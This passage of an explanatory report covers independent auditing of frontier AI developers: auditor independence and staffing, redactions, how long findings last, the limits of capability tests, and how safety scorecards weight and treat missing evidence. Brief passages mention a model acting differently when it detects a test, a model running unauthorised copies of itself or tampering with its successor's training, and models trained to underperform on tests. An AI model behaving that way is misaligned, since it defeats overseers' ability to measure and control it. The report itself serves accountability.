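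| Inspector of auditors | Lenient auditors would be more likely to be caught | The inspector could become lenient |

Several independence requirements are difficult to meet in such a small field. Many AI experts own shares in AI companies, so a complete ban on auditors owning such shares could exclude too many of them. Brundage and colleagues would apply the ban only to lead auditors and have other members of the team disclose their shares. Similarly, someone who recently left a developer could not lead an audit of it but could do a narrow technical task for the auditor.

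In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers would exceed that threshold, since even if it worked equally for all six companies, each would provide 17%. Large accounting firms have thousands of other clients, but their consulting businesses may want to sell to AI developers.

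The money for audits could come from an industry levy, a regulator's fund, large customers or insurers. At $1 million per audit, a low estimate for AAL-2, a pool would need only $6 million a year to audit six developers. Brundage and colleagues think that insurers have a strong interest in accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This holds only for the losses they cover. A catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay, and insurers have no financial reason to care about the excess.

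Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence about which would work. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but the White House accord, the Illinois act and the federal bill all let the developer choose its auditor.

Licensing and inspection could follow the PCAOB model. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several grades and specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. The government would approve its standards. How well this works would depend largely on who controls these bodies. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

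A simpler first step would be to make auditors harder to dismiss. A developer could appoint its auditor for a fixed term, say three years, and be required to explain publicly if it ended the contract early. American public companies must already disclose when they change auditors and whether they had disagreed with the former one. This arrangement would protect an auditor that turned out to be strict and would require no new institution, though it would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor at the start.

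### Are there enough auditors?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had between 15 and 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that sets common standards for such work, had eight founding members, including AVERI, which does not plan to conduct audits. By comparison, 581 firms registered with the PCAOB perform audits under its rules, according to figures in caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

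Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois act in the state's House of Representatives, thinks there are enough firms to perform the audits. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Schweikert (2026) quotes him as saying that both "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms can do the work. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports a similar expectation that developers could use the Big Four or members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

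TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected to the audit requirement. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told lawmakers that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Hiring more auditors would not address this objection. Lawmakers later clarified the qualifications that auditors need, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, which will be one of the auditors' clients.

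The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* is more optimistic. It argues that the 2028 start date leaves enough time to prepare, that the law will encourage people to become auditors, and that checking compliance with a company's own framework is a relatively modest task.

The staffing required supports Didech's view, at least for compliance audits. If each audit took ten people six months, auditing six developers once a year would require 30 full-time workers. Accounting firms could supply many of them, since checking whether a committee met before a release requires little knowledge of AI. Brundage and colleagues also think that broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower assurance levels, but that demand at the highest levels would initially exceed what auditors could supply.

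Specialists are scarcer than these figures suggest. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few people combine technical skill with knowledge of governance, and that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative offers. Brundage proposes building "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. This would spread the expertise over several people, but the companies being audited would still want to hire the few who understand frontier models.

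Rules about fees would not stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of getting a job at the developer. Friendship with staff can also make auditors lenient. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce the risk by rotating auditors, but each new auditor would have to learn how the company works, and companies would need enough qualified people to rotate.

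A larger supply of auditors would make rotation, cooling-off periods and random assignment more practical. But as long as developers choose their own auditors, it would also give them more chances to find a lenient one. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the experiment than the researchers could use, yet the market had produced cheap audits and false readings.

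## How do secrecy, fast change and weak tests limit audits and reports?

Even an auditor with no reason to please its client can produce a report of little use to the public. The developer may redact the evidence, the model may change soon after the audit, or the tests may fail to reveal what the model can do.

### Good and convenient reasons to withhold

In October 2026, Anthropic said it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computation or training, is commercially sensitive. According to Brundage and colleagues, privacy law also limits access to some datasets, and export controls may prevent companies from showing certain information to foreign nationals.

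Secrecy is easiest to defend when publication would endanger the public. Nobody should publish the steps by which a model helped to grow a pathogen, or a flaw in its safeguards that the company hasn't fixed. But a company can usually report how often the model succeeded without identifying the tasks, and it can describe the flaw after fixing it.

Trade secrets are harder to handle, because competitors and the public may want the same fact. Anthropic redacted details from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed on the grounds that they could help other developers. That reason would apply to almost any detailed evidence on the subject. METR found it difficult to describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

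Outsiders can't inspect what a company keeps secret, but they can check whether it applies secrecy consistently. If it publishes scores on a test when they are good but calls them trade secrets when they are bad, its claim of secrecy is suspicious. So is a refusal to give even a rough figure. Kaplan's statement about the training of Claude models shows that a company can give useful information about computation without exact numbers.

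Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since some biological details have to stay secret whoever does the audit. Who decides what to redact matters more. Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one, which is a good argument for not letting the company decide alone.

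### How one redaction can change a paragraph

Suppose that a developer's internal report contains this invented paragraph:

> We asked the model 100 questions about growing and modifying a particular virus, which we name in the appendix. It answered 56 correctly and 14 incorrectly, and refused to answer the other 30. Our threshold for expert-level ability is 60 correct answers, so the model does not meet it.

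The public version reads:

> We asked the model 100 questions about [redacted]. It answered 56 correctly [redacted]. Our threshold for expert-level ability is 60 correct answers, so the model does not meet it.

The first redaction hides the subject of the questions, which a reader doesn't need in order to judge the conclusion. The second hides the model's refusals. The model was right on 56 of the 70 questions it answered, or 80%. If an attacker got around the refusals and the model did equally well on the remaining questions, it would score 80, far above the threshold. Every statement in the public version is true, but a reader would underestimate what the model can do.

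A label such as "trade secret" on the second redaction would help readers only a little. They need someone independent to tell them whether the missing text affects the conclusion. METR was free to do this in its later work at Anthropic. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted report and discussed the redactions Anthropic had made for the public.

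A company can also leave information out without marking a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

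Anthropic stated in the public version of its August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to Brinsa, the private version included an acknowledgement that it plausibly had. Omitting this qualification made the public version sound more certain than Anthropic was.

Longer reports don't solve this problem. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that even when reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors systematically compare a company's public documents with its private ones. Such a comparison would have caught the difference in the August report.

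### Showing auditors what the public cannot see

Several industries already let outsiders study confidential information without taking it away. A company can lend auditors monitored computers or have them work in its offices. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", which are isolated environments for analysing confidential data, and "clean teams", whose members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI developers face a similar problem, because an auditor who has just seen one company's training methods may work for its competitor next. Barring the auditor from doing so would protect the secret, but it would leave fewer experts available when they are already scarce.

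A developer can also limit what each auditor learns by splitting the audit, so that one specialist reads the biological results, another examines security and a third checks the release records. But then the specialists can miss problems that span their areas. The biologist might approve the tests of one version while the third auditor confirms that the company released another, and neither would notice the mismatch. At least the lead auditor must be able to compare what the specialists saw.

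Special hardware called a secure enclave could eventually let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production.

Developers' full reports can also go to a regulator, with a summary for the public. The EU's AI Office already receives developers' full model reports, whereas Illinois is entitled only to redacted audits. A regulator with the full text can act on it, but the public can't tell whether it does. Banking has long had this problem because supervisors' findings about individual banks are normally confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, which the Federal Reserve disclosed only afterwards. An AI regulator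 could reduce the problem by regularly publishing how many serious findings each developer has and how long they have been open.

### How long a finding lasts

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered models from mid-July, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the review came out. A finding can also go out of date while the model stays the same, for example if the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool.

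Suppose a company changes its system at random times, and on average one change every two months is large enough to invalidate an audit finding. A finding has a 61% chance of still being valid after one month (e^(−1/2)) and a 5% chance after six (e^(−3)). With yearly audits, it would describe the current system for an average of about two months out of twelve.

An auditor can deal with this by stating when a conclusion expires. A conclusion can also cover models that don't exist yet. As METR describes it, Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk argued that its assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. This avoids a full assessment for every small update, but it works only if outsiders can tell whether a new model is within the scope. For a finding that a model poses little biological risk, measurable conditions might be:

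- The current model scores no more than five points higher on the biological test than the version the auditor examined.
- The filter for dangerous questions covers every product that uses the model.
- No new customer has a version without the filter.

The first condition must require the developer to compare each update with the version the auditor examined. If the developer compared each update with the previous one instead, five updates could each raise the score by four points, for a total of 20, without breaking the condition.

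Nobody has agreed on how large a change should be before an audit finding expires. Brundage and colleagues contrast this with financial auditing, which has thresholds for what counts as material. They also warn against overreacting to small changes. If findings expire too easily, auditors will spend their time reviewing trivial updates.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore check different things at different speeds:

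| What changes | When to check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security practices | Once or twice a year | A change soon after the auditor leaves |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | When they happen | Events that the company does not report, and a series of small changes |
| The behaviour and settings of models in use | Continuously, with automated monitoring | Anything that nobody programmed the monitor to look for |

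To monitor a product continuously, a program could send it the same few hundred questions every day, confirm that the model and filter are the ones the auditor examined, and alert the auditor to any difference. This would cost little, but it can detect problems only after they appear. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, raised a similar objection to randomly sampling people's interactions with AI, telling Krywko that it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

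Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that the law require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. According to The Decoder, the reports would be due at least every six months, and developers would have 15 days to report serious security incidents. If a company made material changes every two months, a six-month report would still be out of date about two-thirds of the time. Incident reports would matter more at a company changing that fast, because they aren't tied to the six-month schedule.

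### Models in use before release

The state laws require a developer to publish a model report when it makes a model available to outsiders. If a company gives a new model to its own researchers in February and releases it in May, an outside test in late April could find a dangerous tendency before any customer is exposed to it, but the researchers would already have been exposed for more than two months.

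The delay matters most if the danger comes from the model's own actions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company could also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

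Staff at Anthropic use unreleased models. When informal polls in October asked them how much the best internal model sped up their own work, the average answer was about 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight, and the results are weak evidence of how quickly the company as a whole improves its models. But they suggest that unreleased models are part of ordinary work there.

Even METR's eleven-week assessment did not test these models directly. According to Brinsa, METR never asked for access to them. It did learn when each model became available to most employees, which an auditor needs to know to determine whether the company tested a model before its staff began to rely on it. An audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, might not collect these dates, because it covers a particular system and provides little information about internal deployments outside its scope.

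The simplest remedy is to trigger a review when a model enters wide internal use instead of at public release. Companies' own promises may already give auditors something to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for tests among the usual contents of companies' safety policies, and those timelines can cover training as well as release. But a company could avoid a vague trigger by calling months of everyday use "testing". A better trigger would be a fixed number of internal users, or permission for the model to change the company's code without a person's approval.

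Embedded evaluators could observe all this from inside the company. Amodei wants them to assess training processes as well as finished models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) and proposes including them in legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). For now, the company controls what they see. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, but could decline individual requests.

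### What a failed test proves

An auditor with full access and a current model still has to find out what the model can do. To test for a dangerous ability, the auditor tries to make the model use it. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the auditor didn't try hard enough.

An audit can miss a dangerous behaviour by chance. If a model gives a working answer to a dangerous request 2% of the time, an auditor who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no working answer (0.98^50). An attacker who asks 200 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one, though the attacker must also be able to recognise it.

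More attempts would solve that problem, but not if the auditor is using the wrong method. An attacker might find a better prompt, connect the model to specialised software, or retrain it on a few hundred examples. Repeated failures with a simple prompt don't show how well these methods would work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many more people are looking for them. It also says that a common error reviewers find in safety arguments is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

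Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditor had three weeks and API access and found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The conclusion includes these limits on time and access, but a reader may remember only that the auditor found no evidence. The same audit could miss abilities that only sophisticated methods would reveal. A model can also behave differently when it detects a test, which Apollo Research lists as one of the main limits of testing finished models.

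Failing to find a dangerous ability is more informative if auditors have tested a version of the model without safeguards, retrained it on the dangerous task and given experts more time. Auditors can also measure their own skill, as in the experiment with the hidden objective, by searching a copy of the model in which the developer has hidden a harmless ability. If they miss it half the time, finding nothing in the real model should not reassure them much. Even if they find it every time, some doubt remains, because abilities acquired in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones.

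### Why there is no agreed pass mark

An auditor of an AI developer may have an accurate score but nothing to compare it with except the developer's own threshold, whereas the auditors in Gujarat could compare a plant's emissions with a legal limit. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough for an audit. The Frontier Model Forum says that, without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently, so their results are hard to compare.

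Audits are limited partly because a test score does not measure risk. If a model answers 70% of virology questions correctly, nobody can calculate from that score alone how much more likely an attack becomes, because the risk also depends on who has access to the model, their laboratory skills and materials, and how well the safeguards work. The same score might be acceptable for a model available to 50 vetted researchers and unacceptable for one that anyone can download.

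An agreed pass mark would also give companies a target. A developer could train a model to do badly on questions like those in a test of dangerous knowledge while leaving most of that knowledge in place. It could also train on the questions in a test of safe behaviour to get a high score. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. Auditors can also add "canary" data, such as a unique string of characters, to their tests. If a later model can reproduce the string, its developer probably trained on the test. This works better against careless developers than dishonest ones, who could delete the string before training.

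Lawmakers who want a pass mark also have to decide when to set it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. One compromise is for the law to set the goal and an expert body to update the tests. That would prevent an obsolete test from staying in force for years, but the experts would still have to decide which score is low enough to meet the goal.

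### What it costs to let auditors in

Better audits generally require more access, but developers have two serious objections to giving it. The first is security. The Frontier Model Forum thinks assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and should first show that they can protect it. Even a developer that guards its model weights carefully can lose them if it gives a copy to an evaluator with weaker defences.

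METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. These attacks are a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, but a much weaker reason to stop an auditor from examining it there.

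The other objection is delay. Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and the developer can lose customers while its product is held back. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's testing institute, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The deadline would protect companies from a slow agency, but the requirement would then have real force only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up. If CAISI had two teams that each needed four weeks per model, it could evaluate 26 models a year. If developers released 40, the other 14 would go out without a finished evaluation. Without the deadline, those 14 would have to wait. Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay because they could start during training.

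Other industries with dangerous secrets accept permanent inspectors. Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating commercial nuclear plant, and plant operators may not warn their staff that an inspector has arrived. The commission publishes its safety inspection reports but withholds details that could help someone attack a plant. Nuclear operators also have trade secrets and lose money when a reactor is idle, but neither entitles them to keep inspectors out.

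The comparison with AI is imperfect because a reactor may run for decades with much the same design, while an AI auditor has to learn a new system every few months. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors also have legal backing, which private evaluators lack. SE Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison for this reason in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Anthropic could end METR's access and suffer mainly embarrassment, whereas a nuclear operator that locked out an inspector could lose its licence.

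## How can audits and reports be turned into a score?

Few people will read a 150-page system card or a full audit report, so several groups have condensed the public evidence about AI developers into scores. Which company ranks first can depend on what a group counts as evidence, how it treats a company that discloses nothing, and how much weight it gives each item.

### Three existing scorecards

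The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest scope. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence until June 3, and seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It then averaged the experts' grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

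| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
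| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The weakest domain is existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, and that almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to internal deployment, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

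SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34%, OpenAI's 33% and the median framework 18%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. No framework scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. The scores are for frameworks from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

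The remaining scorecard measures whether companies kept promises they made to the Biden White House. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and watermarking, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

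### What counts as evidence

The Future of Life Institute accepts company documents, benchmark results, news reports and answers to its survey, which five of the nine companies returned, as evidence. This lets reviewers consider companies' conduct. For example, they criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors, and gave it an F for current harms.

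But because the evidence is so broad, the overall grade is a poor measure of accountability. The 37 indicators include military contracts and whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could answer fully to a regulator and still reject that statement. The breadth also affects the ranking. xAI has published a safety framework and got a better grade for it than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that have not published one, but it ranks below both of them overall.

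Stelling and colleagues consider only the frameworks, partly because counting papers and model cards would favor large companies, which publish more of them. As a result, a company's conduct doesn't affect its score. xAI lost no points for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A company can also get credit for promising an outside audit even if it picks an incompetent auditor. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits and disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third.

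Wang and colleagues use only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and they give credit for steps in the right direction even if the company also takes steps in the opposite direction. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

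None of the scorecards relies on an audit, so they all depend heavily on companies telling the truth. The Future of Life Institute calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

Readers also need to know how reliable the scores are. Two researchers independently scored the White House commitments and agreed on 76% of the 480 items, which is only moderate because chance alone would produce about 50%. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments such as "advancing privacy". Outsiders cannot calculate comparable figures for SaferAI, whose researchers reviewed each other's scores instead of scoring everything separately, or for the Future of Life Institute, which keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

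### How the scorecards treat silence

Stelling and colleagues give 0% for anything a framework doesn't mention. This is reasonable for a rating of written promises, because outsiders can't enforce an unwritten promise.

Treating silence as failure is less fair when the question is what a company did. Wang and colleagues scored companies this way, although only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Most companies got no points for protecting their model weights, but some may have had excellent security that they didn't want to describe. However, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points for this commitment, which suggests that companies can say something useful about security without revealing much sensitive detail.

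The Future of Life Institute left the decision to its reviewers, and they disagreed. When they graded how companies treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation. But a lack of reports could mean that staff can speak freely or that they are too afraid to report retaliation.

A scorer must also decide what to do with promises that don't apply to a company. Wang and colleagues gave companies that make no audio or image models full marks for watermarking audio and images. Such a company got four of the 30 points automatically, as many as Apple earned in total.

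| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they score | Safety practices in general | Written safety frameworks | Eight promises from 2023 |
| Evidence | Public documents, news, benchmarks, survey | Frameworks only | Companies' own publications |
| Silence | Each reviewer decides | 0% | 0 points |
| Scale | Letter grades | Seven steps from 0% to 100% | Yes or no |
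| Weights | Reviewers' judgment within domains; domains count equally | Set by the researchers; four dimensions count equally | Every indicator counts equally |

Small changes in the weights can change which developer ranks first. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic ranks above OpenAI because it scores much higher on governance (49% to 35%), although OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks. Governance counts for 25% of the total. If it counted for less than about 19%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would rank first.

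The White House scores have the same problem. Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73% if every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if every commitment counts equally. The results differ because some commitments have more indicators than others. Wang and colleagues publish both sets of figures, and neither method is obviously better.

### A worked example with two companies

Suppose an auditor examines two companies that have each made 20 promises. Company A's promises are weak, and it keeps 18 of them. Company B's are strong, and it keeps 15. Company A scores higher on raw compliance, 90% to 75%.

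A scorer who wants to reward demanding promises could multiply each company's compliance by a strictness weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, A scores 36 and B scores 67.5. But another scorer could read the same promises and choose different weights:

| Strictness of A | Strictness of B | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 90 | 75 | A |
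| 0.4 | 0.9 | 36 | 67.5 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 54 | 60 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 63 | 60 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 67.5 | 67.5 | Tie |

B scores higher if the scorer thinks its promises are more than 1.2 times (90 divided by 75) as strict as A's. If A promises to "consider" testing and B names the test and the pass mark, almost any scorer will put the ratio above 1.2. If the frameworks are similar, the ranking depends on a judgment nobody can make precisely.

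Multiplying compliance by adequacy can also give the same score to companies with very different compliance records. A third company with promises as strong as B's that kept only eight of the 20 would score 36 (0.9 × 40), the same as A. But it would have broken 12 promises, each a possible violation of California's law, while A broke two. Compliance and adequacy therefore need separate results.

Now suppose A disclosed everything, but B disclosed nothing about four of its promises. Of the other 16, B kept 15 and broke one. If the scorer treats the four unknowns as failures, B's compliance is 75%, as before. If the scorer leaves them out, B kept 15 of 16, or 94%, and scores higher than A even without strictness weights. B's true compliance is between 75% and 95%, depending on how many of the four promises it kept.

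Leaving missing items out of the score rewards concealment. A could get 100% by hiding its two failures, and B could do the same by hiding its one known failure. Counting missing items as failures removes that reward, but then a company gains nothing by admitting a broken promise instead of hiding it. The best solution is to publish the number of promises kept, broken and unknown, which for B are 15, one and four. An auditor with access to B's confidential records could then investigate the four unknowns and publish the result without the details.

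### Why sustainability ratings disagree

For decades, investors have used a similar kind of score called ESG ratings, which assess how well companies do on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average according to another.

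Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined them, and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might consider lobbying while another ignores it.
- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate labour practices, but one by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits.
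- Weights accounted for only 6%. Two agencies might measure the same things in the same way but disagree about their importance.

The agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board. Their scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59.

AI scorecards differ for the same reasons. IBM scored 95% in the Foundation Model Transparency Index but only 53% on the White House commitments, mainly because the two scorecards cover different things. Differences in measurement may explain why Stelling and colleagues put Meta's framework slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put it slightly behind. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers did the grading. Both companies also updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so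 the results are not directly comparable.

The strictness weight in the two-company example is a measurement, which is why the weights seem to decide everything there despite the 6% that Berg and colleagues found. Two scorers who give A's promises 0.4 and 0.7 have read the same text and judged it differently, so agreeing on a formula would not settle their dispute. They would need to agree on what counts as a strict promise, for example one that names a test, a score and a consequence.

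Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Anthropic leads or ties for the lead in all six of the Future of Life Institute's domains. It may deserve those scores, but reviewers who admire a company's research could also grade its governance more generously. Having different people grade each domain without seeing the other grades would reduce this risk.

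### Six indicators to publish separately

The author drew the following six indicators from the proposals and cases described so far, and no organisation publishes them as a set. Each is defined so that two raters could apply it consistently, and each can be manipulated in a different way.

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commitments audited | Commitments that an outside auditor checked, divided by all commitments in the framework, including those too vague to check | The audit report and the version of the framework that applied | Delete difficult commitments, or split an easy one into five |
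| Assurance level | The AAL (1 to 4) that the auditor reached for each main conclusion | The auditor's account of its time, access and methods | Get a high level on one narrow question and advertise it as a result for the whole company |
| Material deviations found and fixed | The number found, and the number that the auditor has retested and confirmed as fixed | The audit report and a follow-up | Hire a lenient auditor, or "fix" a deviation by loosening the rule |
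| Days from release to report | Days from the first outside access to a model until its report is public, with a separate count from the start of wide internal use | Deployment logs and publication dates | Publish a thin report on time, or call the release a test |
| Share of text redacted | Words removed, divided by words in the full document, with the auditor's view on whether the removals affect the conclusions | The unredacted document, which state laws require companies to keep | Leave sensitive facts out of the original, or pad the document |
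| Incidents reported on time | Incidents reported to the authorities by the legal deadline, divided by all reportable incidents the auditor can find | Internal logs and confidential reports to the state | Classify incidents as too minor to report, or stop looking for them |

Several of these indicators need an auditor because the public cannot see some of the figures needed to calculate them. Outsiders can count the incidents a company has disclosed, but they don't know how many occurred. They can see that parts of a published document are redacted, but they usually can't tell how many words were removed. An auditor can supply both figures without revealing the confidential information.

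A company that makes weak promises could still score perfectly on all six indicators. Anyone who uses the indicators should therefore also consult an adequacy assessment or, until one exists, a rating of the framework like SaferAI's.

### Why more reported incidents can be good news

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how many occur, how many it notices and how many of those it reports. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, notices 30 and reports 15. It then improves its monitoring and promises staff that they won't be punished for reporting incidents. The next year it has 80 incidents, notices 60 and reports 54. Incidents have fallen by a fifth, but reports have more than tripled. A scorecard that deducts points for each report would lower the developer's score even though it had become safer and more honest.

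For this reason, the indicator above uses the share of incidents reported on time instead of the total number. But it still misses incidents that neither the company nor the auditor noticed. Auditors can estimate how many there are with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the company's monitoring finds 40 incidents and the auditor, searching the logs independently, finds 30, of which 20 are also on the company's list. The company therefore caught two-thirds of the auditor's incidents. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 60 (40 divided by two-thirds), and about ten are on neither list.

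This estimate is probably too low, because spectacular incidents are easy for both to find and well-hidden ones are hard for both. It is still more informative than a count of reports. The severity of the reported incidents also matters. Many reports of minor problems that staff caught early suggest that monitoring works. A few reports of serious harm, with none of minor problems, suggest that the company detects only the most obvious incidents.

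### Goodhart's law

Each of the six indicators could become less useful once companies care about it. This is an example of Goodhart's law. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure works because it usually accompanies something that matters. For example, companies that publish their reports promptly may tend to be the ones that finish their tests before release. If a deadline becomes a target, careless companies will also publish promptly, and punctuality will no longer distinguish them from careful ones.

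Safety frameworks are especially easy to tailor to a score because they consist of text. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 51%, almost three times the median, by adopting the best current practice on every criterion. They take this as evidence that better frameworks are feasible, and assume that better frameworks accompany lower risk. But a company could also raise its score in an afternoon, without reducing risk, by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks and changing nothing else.

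A target of perfect compliance would instead tempt developers to remove text from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, from August 2025, omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Whatever xAI's reasons, an auditor checking compliance with the final version would have had no such thresholds to apply.

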